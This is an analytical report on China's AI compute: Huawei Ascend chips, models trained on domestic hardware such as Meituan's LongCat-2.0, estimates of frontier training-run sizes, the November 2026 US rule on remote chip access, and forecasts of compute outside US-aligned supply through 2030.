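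Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. Part of the difficulty is the hardware. Earlier Ascend chips apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, whereas CUDA programs consist of many small threads, so engineers have to rewrite CUDA code instead of converting it. The Ascend 950 adds support for threads. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code, so outside developers can fix problems themselves.

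The jump from 12 to 34 per cent utilisation in Shenzhen shows that the software was wasting much of the available performance and that a skilled team can recover a good deal of it. Designing the model for the chip can also recover performance. Ascend chips are strong at multiplying large matrices and weaker at the small operations between them, so China Telecom gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. This raised training throughput by about 10 per cent.

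As more developers train on Ascend, CANN should improve faster, much as CUDA did. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### Which models have developers trained on Chinese chips?

In the best-known attempt, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Only two of the 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells data on Chinese firms.

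Some other efforts in 2025 used Chinese chips for only part of the training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes how Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mix of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips for continued pre-training, which means training an existing model on more text. China Telecom went further that December with a family of models, the largest with more than a trillion parameters, which were trained entirely on Ascend chips, according to the *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025).

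As of 17 June 2026, none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*). Less than two weeks later, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reported that it was trained on Chinese chips and compared its size with that of DeepSeek's latest flagship.

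| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Chips | Work done on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3-MoE (China Telecom) | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | | Ascend | All training |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 50,000, maker unnamed | All training, and serving |
| Xing 4 (China Telecom) | 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as adapted in Shenzhen | 1.6 trillion | | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training only |

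The most important case is Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The *LongCat-2.0* model card reports pre-training on more than 35 trillion tokens over millions of chip-days, and says the company never had to return to an earlier copy of the model. The card calls the hardware "AI ASIC superpods" without naming a maker. The chips are almost certainly Huawei's, because 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, describes how Meituan's engineers handled faults in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. The engineers cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent and reached a steady pace of over a trillion tokens a day. The model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6.

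China Telecom's cluster for Xing 4 has as many chips as one of Huawei's new SuperPoDs, but they are older 910Cs in smaller groups, with slower links between the groups. In early December, the company released a preview of Xing 4.1, which also has 285 billion parameters. China Telecom is now using Ascend chips to train a model with over a trillion parameters.

The fourth row is a much smaller achievement because post-training, which teaches a finished model to follow instructions or do particular kinds of work, usually takes far less computing than pre-training. The Shenzhen institute's training data for its specialised task included only about 10,000 worked examples. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that what appears to be the same project used a cluster of 1,000 chips. Headlines about DeepSeek models "on Huawei chips"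 often refer to post-training or to serving, where Ascend is already well established. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models on Ascend (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

Chinese developers are planning more pre-training on domestic chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on such chips to prepare for larger runs. DeepSeek plans to train its next flagship, V5, on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If that run succeeds, it will be a good measure of how much CANN has improved since R2. Other Chinese chipmakers have demonstrated less so far. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained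 on 224 Hygon chips and small enough to run on personal devices.

Any count of such models is incomplete because many developers don't say what hardware they used. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of about 4,000 of the most-downloaded open models and found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40 per cent. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose own documents recorded training on Ascend, although news reports suggested that DeepSeek had trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The published record probably also overstates the domestic share of Chinese training, because developers have good reason to advertise runs on domestic chips and keep quiet about runs on smuggled ones.

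### How large was the LongCat run?

A standard rule gives the number of operations in a pre-training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) explains in estimating the compute behind a range of open models. For LongCat-2.0, that gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations.

If China Telecom used as many tokens for Xing 4, its run took about a third as many operations.

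The same rule gives a rough estimate of utilisation on Meituan's cluster. A trillion tokens a day is about 3.3 × 10^18 operations a second, or 6.7 × 10^13 for each of the 50,000 chips. That is about 8 per cent of peak speed if the chips were 910Cs, or 20 per cent if they were older 910Bs. True utilisation was probably higher, because the rule leaves out the extra work of handling very long texts, and some of the chips may have been serving users or standing by as spares. Even so, about 8,300 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could have done the same work in the same 35 days.

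So Meituan has shown that a Chinese cluster can finish a long run reliably, but it used a great many chips for the result.

### How many chips would a frontier run take?

Take a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the size of LongCat-2.0's. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation it does 4 × 10^14, which is 3.46 × 10^19 a day. The run therefore needs

5 × 10^26 ÷ 3.46 × 10^19 ≈ 14.5 million chip-days,

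or 145,000 H100s for 100 days. That is more than the 128,000 H100e that ChinaTalk's workload estimate allowed for all AI training in China. At 20 per cent utilisation the run would need 290,000.

Forty per cent is a good result on any hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300s, and 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. The Shenzhen institute did better on Ascend, though with a different model and in post-training. The lower figure is therefore a reasonable assumption for a developer on either side, and a Chinese developer has fewer spare chips to make up for it.

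Leading US developers keep the size of their largest runs secret, so an estimate for 2026 has to be based on how many chips they have. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and final training runs probably used less than a quarter of that. Using a full quarter of that compute for one 100-day run, at 40 per cent utilisation, would give about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, the same calculation would give about 6 × 10^27 by the end of the year. Both are upper estimates, because OpenAI trains more than one model.

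| Run | Operations | H100s for 100 days at 40% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 10^25 | 2,900 | 5,800 |
| Worked example | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 290,000 |
| OpenAI's upper limit, start of 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 430,000 | 870,000 |
| OpenAI's upper limit, end of 2026 | 6 × 10^27 | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |

At 20 per cent utilisation, the last run would use every chip in the outside pool, about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026.

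The worked example would take about 180,000 Huawei 910Cs at 40 per cent utilisation, or 360,000 at 20 per cent. The higher number is about a third of all the 910Cs Huawei will have made by the end of 2026. With 950DTs, it would take 290,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, nearly all of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Meituan's cluster would need almost five years at the pace it kept for LongCat-2.0.

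A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer. Running for 200 days would halve the number of chips needed, but the model would reach users three months later, when rivals may have better ones. Better methods reduce the operations needed to reach a given capability, so a developer that only wants to match last year's frontier can use a smaller run.

### Experiments and users need the same chips

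Developers also need chips for work before the final training run. Researchers first train many smaller models to choose the design, data and settings, because a mistake in a 100-day run is very expensive. China Telecom compared different shapes for its 285-billion-parameter model, tested its training methods on 1,024 chips, and tested its fix for slow host computers on 512 before using all 8,192.

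Post-training then needs chips for two jobs. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks and to update the model according to the results. China Telecom uses a separate group of chips for each job. Generating attempts is much the same work as serving users, so Nvidia's H20 and other high-bandwidth chips are useful for this even if they are weak at pre-training.

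Serving users takes a large share of the remaining chips, and a company with a popular product gives up a lot of revenue when it moves those chips to training. Chi and Xu report that an Ascend chip running DeepSeek's software earns about 118 yuan, or $17.60, an hour at off-peak prices. Meituan's training run used about 42 million chip-hours if all 50,000 chips worked on it for 35 days. At $17.60 an hour, serving users for the same number of chip-hours would have earned about $740 million, assuming there were enough customers to keep the chips busy.

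OpenAI's figures suggest that a developer would need 580,000 H100s in total to have 145,000 for the run in the worked example, if a quarter of its chips are available for final runs. It could manage with half that total, 290,000, if it stopped all its experiments for the 100 days and used every chip for the run except those serving users. But its next model would then probably be late.

| Worked example (5 × 10^26 operations) | At 40% | At 20% |
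|---|---|---|
| Final run alone | 145,000 | 290,000 |
| Total, with experiments paused | 290,000 | 580,000 |
| Total, with experiments continuing | 580,000 | 1.16 million |

The largest total is about a third of the outside pool at the end of 2026, and many competing firms share that pool. The shortage is already affecting what these firms release. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released its M4 model in December 2026, and its founder rated the model 50 out of 100, citing limited computing power as the main reason.

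Chinese developers can ease the shortage by handling requests on 950PRs and H20s, which frees H100s, B200s and 910Cs for training. A developer with mixed hardware can therefore put more than a quarter of its best training chips into a final run, if it has enough of them in one place.

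## Do tighter US controls shrink the outside pool or help it grow?

US rules that took effect in November 2026 could cut Chinese developers off from most of the chips they rent abroad, which supply about a quarter of their compute. Losing these chips would not shrink the outside pool, because rented chips are not part of it. Other parts of the rules should slow smuggling and make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. But if losing Nvidia's chips leads Chinese companies to build more memory and chip plants, the pool could still be larger by 2030 than it would have been without the rules.

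### Denial or dependence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones. In June 2026, he said that national security should guide technology policy but that officials should be specific about the risks before they restrict exports, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

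Rhodium Group puts Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls on the other side. They think AI may be only months from building its own successors and that the United States should therefore use its lead in compute now. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia would like to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Huang's best evidence is that Chinese companies turned to Chinese chips as American ones became harder to get. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new compute, and it now has more orders than it can fill, even after raising prices. Alibaba says it will train its next-generation model on Chinese chips. Each large training run on these chips also helps engineers find and fix faults in Chinese software, and those faults are one of the main reasons developers still prefer Nvidia.

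The best evidence against Huang comes from when Washington loosened its controls. In July 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, but Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged firms from buying it. Something similar happened with the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licence review, but only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, out of a possible one million. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without US chips to become self-reliant. If so, offering more of them would do little to keep China dependent.

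The H200 was an imperfect test, though, because the licences came with demanding terms. The Federal Register text caps shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen their own customers so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article from a data-centre company, also lists a 25 per cent tariff and third-party testing. By January 2026, Chinese buyers had also seen the United States restrict one Nvidia chip after another. A company that expects another ban has good reason not to rely on the next chip, even if it wants it.

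Beijing also seems to have limited legal imports of American chips more than their use. Chinese firms continued to depend on US chips, but mostly on Nvidia hardware that they rented abroad or bought at high prices in smuggled servers. The November rule tries to cut off the rentals.

### What the November rule requires

Renting computing power had been legal because of how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined an export. The agency concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its rules, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. By contrast, a Chinese company's foreign branches have needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world since November 2023, as BIS confirmed in May in its *Guidance Regarding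 Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence before sending chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule still does not treat renting access to chips as an export. The licence requirement applies to exports and later transfers abroad, so it does not obviously cover chips that stay in the United States.

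The limit applies to the total a data centre provides to all such companies, so several small Chinese customers can exceed it together. It also applies across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share work as a single unit. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s running for 100 days could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the LongCat-2.0 run. The 5 × 10^26-operation run described earlier would need about 190 sites of that size, and connecting them for the run would make them one linked data centre under the rule.

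Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online, are exempt. ByteDance and Alibaba run very large ones. A data centre using this exemption would need a way to tell whether a customer was training a recommender or a language model, since both can use the same chips.

A separate rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud provider can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence to serve Chinese firms there above the limit.

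Foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre processor unless they could show otherwise. The rule also gives them fewer ways to show this if the chip's designer or its parent company is in China or another restricted country. This could help prevent a repeat of the case in which front companies ordered 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC for Huawei.

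| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | Date on BIS's announcement |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule published and in force |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for existing providers to obtain a licence |

Existing providers have until 90 days after the rule took effect to get a licence. BIS says those without one by then will "face future export restrictions", which is little threat to an owner that already has all the chips it needs. If such an owner kept serving Chinese customers, its chips would in practice join the outside pool. Chinese firms rent about 1.1 million H100e, so if the owners of a quarter of that capacity ignored the deadline, the pool would grow by about 8 per cent.

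BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so how much renting stops will depend on how many it approves. It has not published a target.

### The Entity List and Congress

On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had delayed listing Megaspeed for months.

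A listed company may be able to avoid these restrictions by buying through an affiliate. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule in 2025 to extend such restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the rule until 10 January 2027. The postponement came in the same month that Washington restricted renting.

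According to Introl, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close the rental loophole. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

A law would be harder to reverse than the November rule. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and a president who changed course could have it withdrawn. The document that restricts renting also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the previous administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. A Chinese company deciding whether to build its own capacity has to guess whether the new restrictions will last longer than the Diffusion Rule did.

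### The first effects

Most of the evidence so far dates from the two weeks around the rule's publication, and some of it comes from unnamed sources.

| Company | Reported effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Next Hunyuan model will take longer | Company statement |
| Alibaba | Cloud growth may slow from 53 per cent to between 30 and 45 per cent | Company statement |
| Nvidia | No longer shipping H200s to China | Company statement |
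| Nvidia | Stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries | Three unnamed people |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.5 model may slip to early 2027 or later | Unnamed source |
| Moonshot | Time between major models may double to about a year | Unnamed people |

Tencent has given the clearest account. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that its president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China" because all Chinese firms would have fewer advanced chips. 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, adds that Tencent has left some prepaid computing contracts, but that its cloud revenue and ability to serve users are unaffected for now. This fits the earlier evidence that large Chinese companies train models on rented chips abroad while keeping users' data at home.

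Tencent's accounts suggest how much it had been relying on such contracts. Its free cash flow for the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments, which therefore came to 86 billion yuan, or roughly $12 billion. If all of that went on rented chips at the price in Tencent's Japanese contract, it would cover about 380,000 H100e, a third of what all Chinese firms rent. This is an upper limit, because some of the money probably went on other things.

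Alibaba expects slower growth for about a year. Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, reports that the chief executive warned the company may scale back its plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres until its own chips are ready. EconoTimes reports that Alibaba expects cloud growth to return to its earlier pace in 2028. This timetable supports both sides of the dispute, because losing American chips hurts Alibaba now, but the company plans to replace them with Chinese ones.

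These statements to investors deserve more weight than the anonymous reports because misleading investors is risky, although companies sometimes blame a foreign government for problems that have other causes. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries*, attributes the news of the halt to three people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, and says that Nvidia declined to comment. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, reportedly told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that their orders would not ship. The Straits Times, in *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), notes that the halt may be temporary. A pause would be natural while Nvidia works out which orders need a licence.

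The reports about Zhipu and Moonshot also come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The model was already behind schedule, so a rule that took effect on the 19th cannot account for the whole delay. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) also blames new safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Moonshot's expected delay is easier to connect to the rule, because the company rents its training chips and prefers foreign providers. Its Kimi K4 model may not appear until mid-2027.

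Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects companies like these two to suffer most, and DeepSeek to cope better because it already uses Huawei chips for some work. Sun also told Bloomberg that training frontier models requires the most advanced processors. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 suggests that claim is too strong, although Meituan needed 50,000 chips for a training run far smaller than a frontier one.

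### What changes within a year

Before the rule, IFP expected Chinese firms to have 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million that they rented. Losing all the rented chips would cut their total by about a third but leave the outside pool at 6.0 million, which would then be all of their compute instead of about two-thirds.

Chinese factories can't fill a gap of 2.8 million H100e in that time, because the memory shortage limits them to about 1.1 million a year. More orders from Tencent or Alibaba would mainly raise the price of Huawei's chips and change who gets them. On this timescale Huang's argument is weak, because Huawei already has customers for everything it can make.

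Some of the demand could move to smugglers. EconoTimes reports that prices for restricted chips inside China have risen, which makes smuggling more profitable. But the new licences for Southeast Asia should also make chips harder for smugglers to obtain, and Megaspeed's listing removes one large buyer. In its forecast, IFP assumed a sharp rise in China's imports of US-designed chips in 2027, which now looks too high because Nvidia is no longer shipping H200s and Southeast Asia is under tighter control. The pool at the end of 2027 is therefore more likely to be below 6.0 million H100e than above it, and could be as low as the 4.6 million expected if imports stopped altogether.

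Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, combined with ending H200 licences, would double the American lead in 2027, giving the US twelve times China's compute. The estimate includes rented chips in China's compute, so much of the change would come from compute that was never in the outside pool.

### What could change by 2030

Huang's argument is stronger over several years, because high prices and reliable customers can help fund new factories. If Chinese chip designers will pay more for HBM, the memory maker CXMT has more reason to switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM.

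Using Epoch's figures for Huawei, it is possible to estimate how large a switch would replace the rented chips. If CXMT moved an extra tenth of its 300,000 wafers a month to HBM, the result over a year would be

30,000 × 12 months × 12 stacks ≈ 4.3 million stacks of HBM,

enough for about 1.1 million Ascend 950DTs, or 0.54 million H100e. To replace 2.8 million H100e between 2028 and 2030, CXMT would have to move about 17 per cent of its wafers to HBM for three years, on top of the 20 per cent that Epoch's inputs already assume for 2028. The outside pool would then be 2.8 million H100e larger than without the rule.

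That is possible, but CXMT would need more equipment and much better yields. It is also unclear how much of any expansion the rule would cause. Huawei brought forward its next chips in September 2026, and Alibaba announced its Zhenwu V900 chip the same month, both before the rule appeared. Earlier US controls and Beijing's own policy may have encouraged these plans. Because the rule adds to an existing effort, it would cause only part of China's growth by 2030.

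Tencent's Martin Lau expects the American restrictions to slow AI down but thinks China's own suppliers will catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that he expects those suppliers to help with inference first. If Chinese chips take over serving users, Tencent can move its Nvidia chips to training, so even Chinese chips that are poor at training would help it train models.

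Refusing to sell or rent Nvidia chips increases demand for Huawei's, but refusing to sell advanced lithography and memory tools limits how many chips Huawei can make. Huang's objection applies to tools as well, because a ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. But substitutes for these tools take much longer to build than substitutes for chips, and Epoch does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. Restricting tools is therefore more likely than restricting chip rentals to make the outside pool smaller in 2030.

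### Renting, selling and safeguards

Selling chips to China and renting them out have opposite effects on safeguards, though Huang treats them as much the same when he argues for keeping China dependent. If Nvidia sold China the million H200s that the January policy could have allowed, the outside pool would grow from about 3.5 million to 4.5 million H100e. If cloud companies rented out the same million chips, the pool would not grow, and the chips would stay under a supplier's control.

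| US measure | Outside pool within a year | Outside pool by 2030 | Compute that can carry conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to rent | Little change | Probably larger | Much less |
| Refuse to sell H200s | Smaller, if China would have bought them | Uncertain | Little change |
| Stop smuggling | Smaller | Probably smaller | Little change |
| Restrict chipmaking tools and foreign foundries | Little change | Smaller | Little change |

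A ban on renting therefore has a drawback that the other measures do not. A developer such as Moonshot, which reportedly depends on foreign data centres, would have had strong reasons to accept a provider's safeguards, because the provider could cut off its access to chips. A ban removes that leverage, and any models the developer then trained on Chinese or smuggled hardware would carry no such safeguards.

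So far, this has meant losing a chance to require safeguards more than losing any existing protection. US export rules did not require Chinese customers to adopt safeguards against misuse, and Chinese firms trained leading models on rented chips without such a requirement. A ban does some good if a developer would have refused safeguards anyway. If it delays Moonshot's next model by six months, other developers and governments have six more months to prepare for what the model can do.

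How much that delay matters depends partly on when AI begins building its own successors, which is disputed. If that begins in 2027 and gives the leader a lasting advantage, slowing other developers for a year could matter more than any change in the outside pool by 2030. If progress is more gradual, the delay will soon lose its value, while Chinese plants built to replace American chips will keep producing for many years.

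The November rule leaves room for a compromise. BIS could license a data centre to serve Chinese developers on condition that they adopt agreed safeguards, and make the provider responsible for cutting off any that did not. The H200 licences are a partial precedent, since they required buyers to control who used the chips remotely but did not cover how a model should behave. Rhodium Group considers a related arrangement in which large American cloud companies handle Chinese firms' remote access. The American lead in compute would shrink, but more of China's training would run on machines that a US supplier could switch off.

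Such an offer would work best if made soon, while Chinese developers are short of chips and have few alternatives. Alibaba expects its cloud business to be growing at its old pace again by 2028, and by then a developer may have enough Chinese hardware to turn the offer down.

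## What share of frontier training could run outside by 2027 and 2030?

None of the main published forecasts, which cover chips or total compute, predicts what share of frontier training will run outside US-aligned supply, so that share has to be estimated from a compute forecast and assumptions about how developers will use the compute. Under middle assumptions, compute outside US-aligned supply falls from about 7 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 to 5 per cent at the end of 2027 and 4 per cent at the end of 2030, even though the amount grows fivefold. The 2030 figure could be anywhere from 1 to 16 per cent. The outside share of frontier training is probably lower still, unless Chinese firms or the Chinese government concentrate their chips on a few large runs.

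### Rhodium Group's two paths

Rhodium Group compares two courses for US policy. On the transactional path, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. On the robust path, it enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The forecasts give the compute gap, with rented chips counted on the Chinese side. If the gap is g, the Chinese share of the two countries' total is

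1 ÷ (1 + g).

| US policy | Year | Chinese chip production | Compute gap | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 2027 | | 7 times | 12% |
| Transactional | 2030 | Weak growth | 5 times | 17% |
| Transactional | 2030 | Strong growth | 3 times | 25% |
| Robust enforcement | 2027 | | 12 times | 8% |
| Robust enforcement | 2030 | Weak growth | 17 times | 6% |
| Robust enforcement | 2030 | Strong growth | 5 times | 17% |

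The shares in the table count only the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including China's own chips. About 18 per cent went elsewhere, so the Chinese shares in the table would be about a fifth smaller as shares of the world total. An older forecast, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, put China at 15 per cent of advanced AI chips in 2024 and the United States at 75 per cent, and projected little change through 2027.

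The transactional path gives Chinese firms more compute than the robust one, but much of the extra compute is rented and so stays outside the pool. If US compute in 2030 is set at 100, Chinese firms have 20 on the transactional path and 6 on the robust one when chip production is weak. When production is strong, they have 33 and 20. Access to American chips therefore adds roughly 13 or 14 in either case.

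If Chinese firms rented all of that, the outside pool would be the same size on both paths, at 6 or 20 depending on how much Chinese factories produce. If they bought it all, the transactional pool would be 20 or 33. The actual size should be closer to the first case, because the transactional path is built around renting. This comparison assumes that China makes the same number of chips on both paths. Jensen Huang would dispute that, since he expects tighter controls to speed up Chinese production.

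Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two paths. For the outside pool, this could be worse than either path, because Washington might restrict renting, which removes compute that suppliers could attach conditions to, and still fail to stop smuggling, which adds compute free of such conditions.

### A forecast for 2026, and what happened

Forecasts for a single year can go badly wrong, as one for 2026 shows. Erich Grunewald expected China to acquire chips equivalent to about 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, with a 90 per cent range from 150,000 to 600,000. He thought about 60 per cent would be legally imported H200s and 25 per cent would be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei.

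The forecast is about 800,000 H100e. The outcomes below are based on earlier estimates, and the estimates for Huawei and smuggling are still rough.

| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Outcome (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | 40,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends | 120,000 | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | 1.2 to 1.5 million |

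The total was near the top of Grunewald's range, but for almost the opposite reasons. Compared with what he expected, there were a twelfth as many licensed H200s, and Huawei's output was more than four times as high. There were signs of this by the spring. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reported that H200 shipments had stalled, while Huawei had a full order book for its 950PR and expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

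The H200 error came from assuming that permitted sales would happen. A forecast for 2027 or 2030 should therefore not include large licensed imports just because US rules allow them.

Grunewald was right that a shortage of HBM would hold Huawei back, but Huawei avoided part of the shortage by using slower memory in half its chips.

The errors partly cancelled out, probably in part because some buyers who could not get H200s, or did not want to rely on them, bought smuggled chips instead. But the missing H200s do not explain Huawei's higher output, because Huawei sold everything it could make.

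All these chips belong to the outside pool, so it grew faster in 2026 than Grunewald expected, but with chips less suited to training. Nearly half a million H200s would have given Chinese developers a single type of chip with fast memory and mature software. Instead, they got 750,000 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts.

### The outside share of compute

The table combines estimates from earlier sections into a range for the outside pool, because no forecaster has published one. Each column starts with the pool at the end of 2026, adds new chips, and divides the sum by a world total. The low case pairs a small pool with fast growth elsewhere, and the high case does the reverse, so that the range is as wide as the evidence allows.

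| Million H100e | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside pool, end of 2026 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Chinese-made chips added in 2027 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Imported chips added in 2027 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| **Outside pool, end of 2027** | 4.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Chinese-made chips added, 2028 to 2030 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 26.5 |
| Imported chips added, 2028 to 2030 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| **Outside pool, end of 2030** | 10.6 | 17.9 | 36.5 |
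| World total, end of 2026 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| World total, end of 2027 | 115 | 100 | 80 |
| World total, end of 2030 | 730 | 490 | 230 |
| **Outside share, end of 2026** | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| **Outside share, end of 2027** | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| **Outside share, end of 2030** | 1% | 4% | 16% |

The low case for the 2026 pool assumes that smugglers have brought in only about 0.7 million H100e in total and that Chinese makers have produced slightly less than expected. The high case assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate are mostly Blackwells. For 2027, the low case assumes that imports stop, and the high case assumes that they grow as fast as IFP projected before the November rule.

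Chinese production matters most after that. In the low case, it rises from 1.5 million H100e in 2028 to 3 million in 2030, and in the middle case, it rises from 2.2 million to 6 million. The high case reaches 18 million, the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei.

Sales forecasts give a rough check on these figures. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese suppliers will sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. The bank expects them to sell about $58 billion in 2030, which is 86 per cent of a $67 billion market. Chinese makers are producing about 1.1 million H100e this year, so the price is about $19,000 per H100e. At that price, $58 billion would buy 3 million H100e in 2030, as in the low case. At half the price, it would buy 6 million, as in the middle case. For it to buy 18 million, the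 price would have to fall by five-sixths. That could happen if Huawei doubled its chips' speed three times without charging more per chip, but doing so would be remarkable.

The world totals are just as uncertain. The middle figure for 2026 adds Nvidia's expected 23 million H100e for the year to the 20 million that existed in the spring, and assumes that Google, Amazon and other makers together add a third as much as Nvidia. This slightly overstates the total, because some of the 20 million date from early 2026 and are counted twice. The high case uses a lower estimate of American production, 6.89 million B300-equivalents (about 17 million H100e), which David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites from IFP.

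Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. The middle case adds a third for other makers and then holds production at 130 million a year through 2030. In the low case, production keeps growing by half each year, and in the high case, the world adds only 50 million H100e a year.

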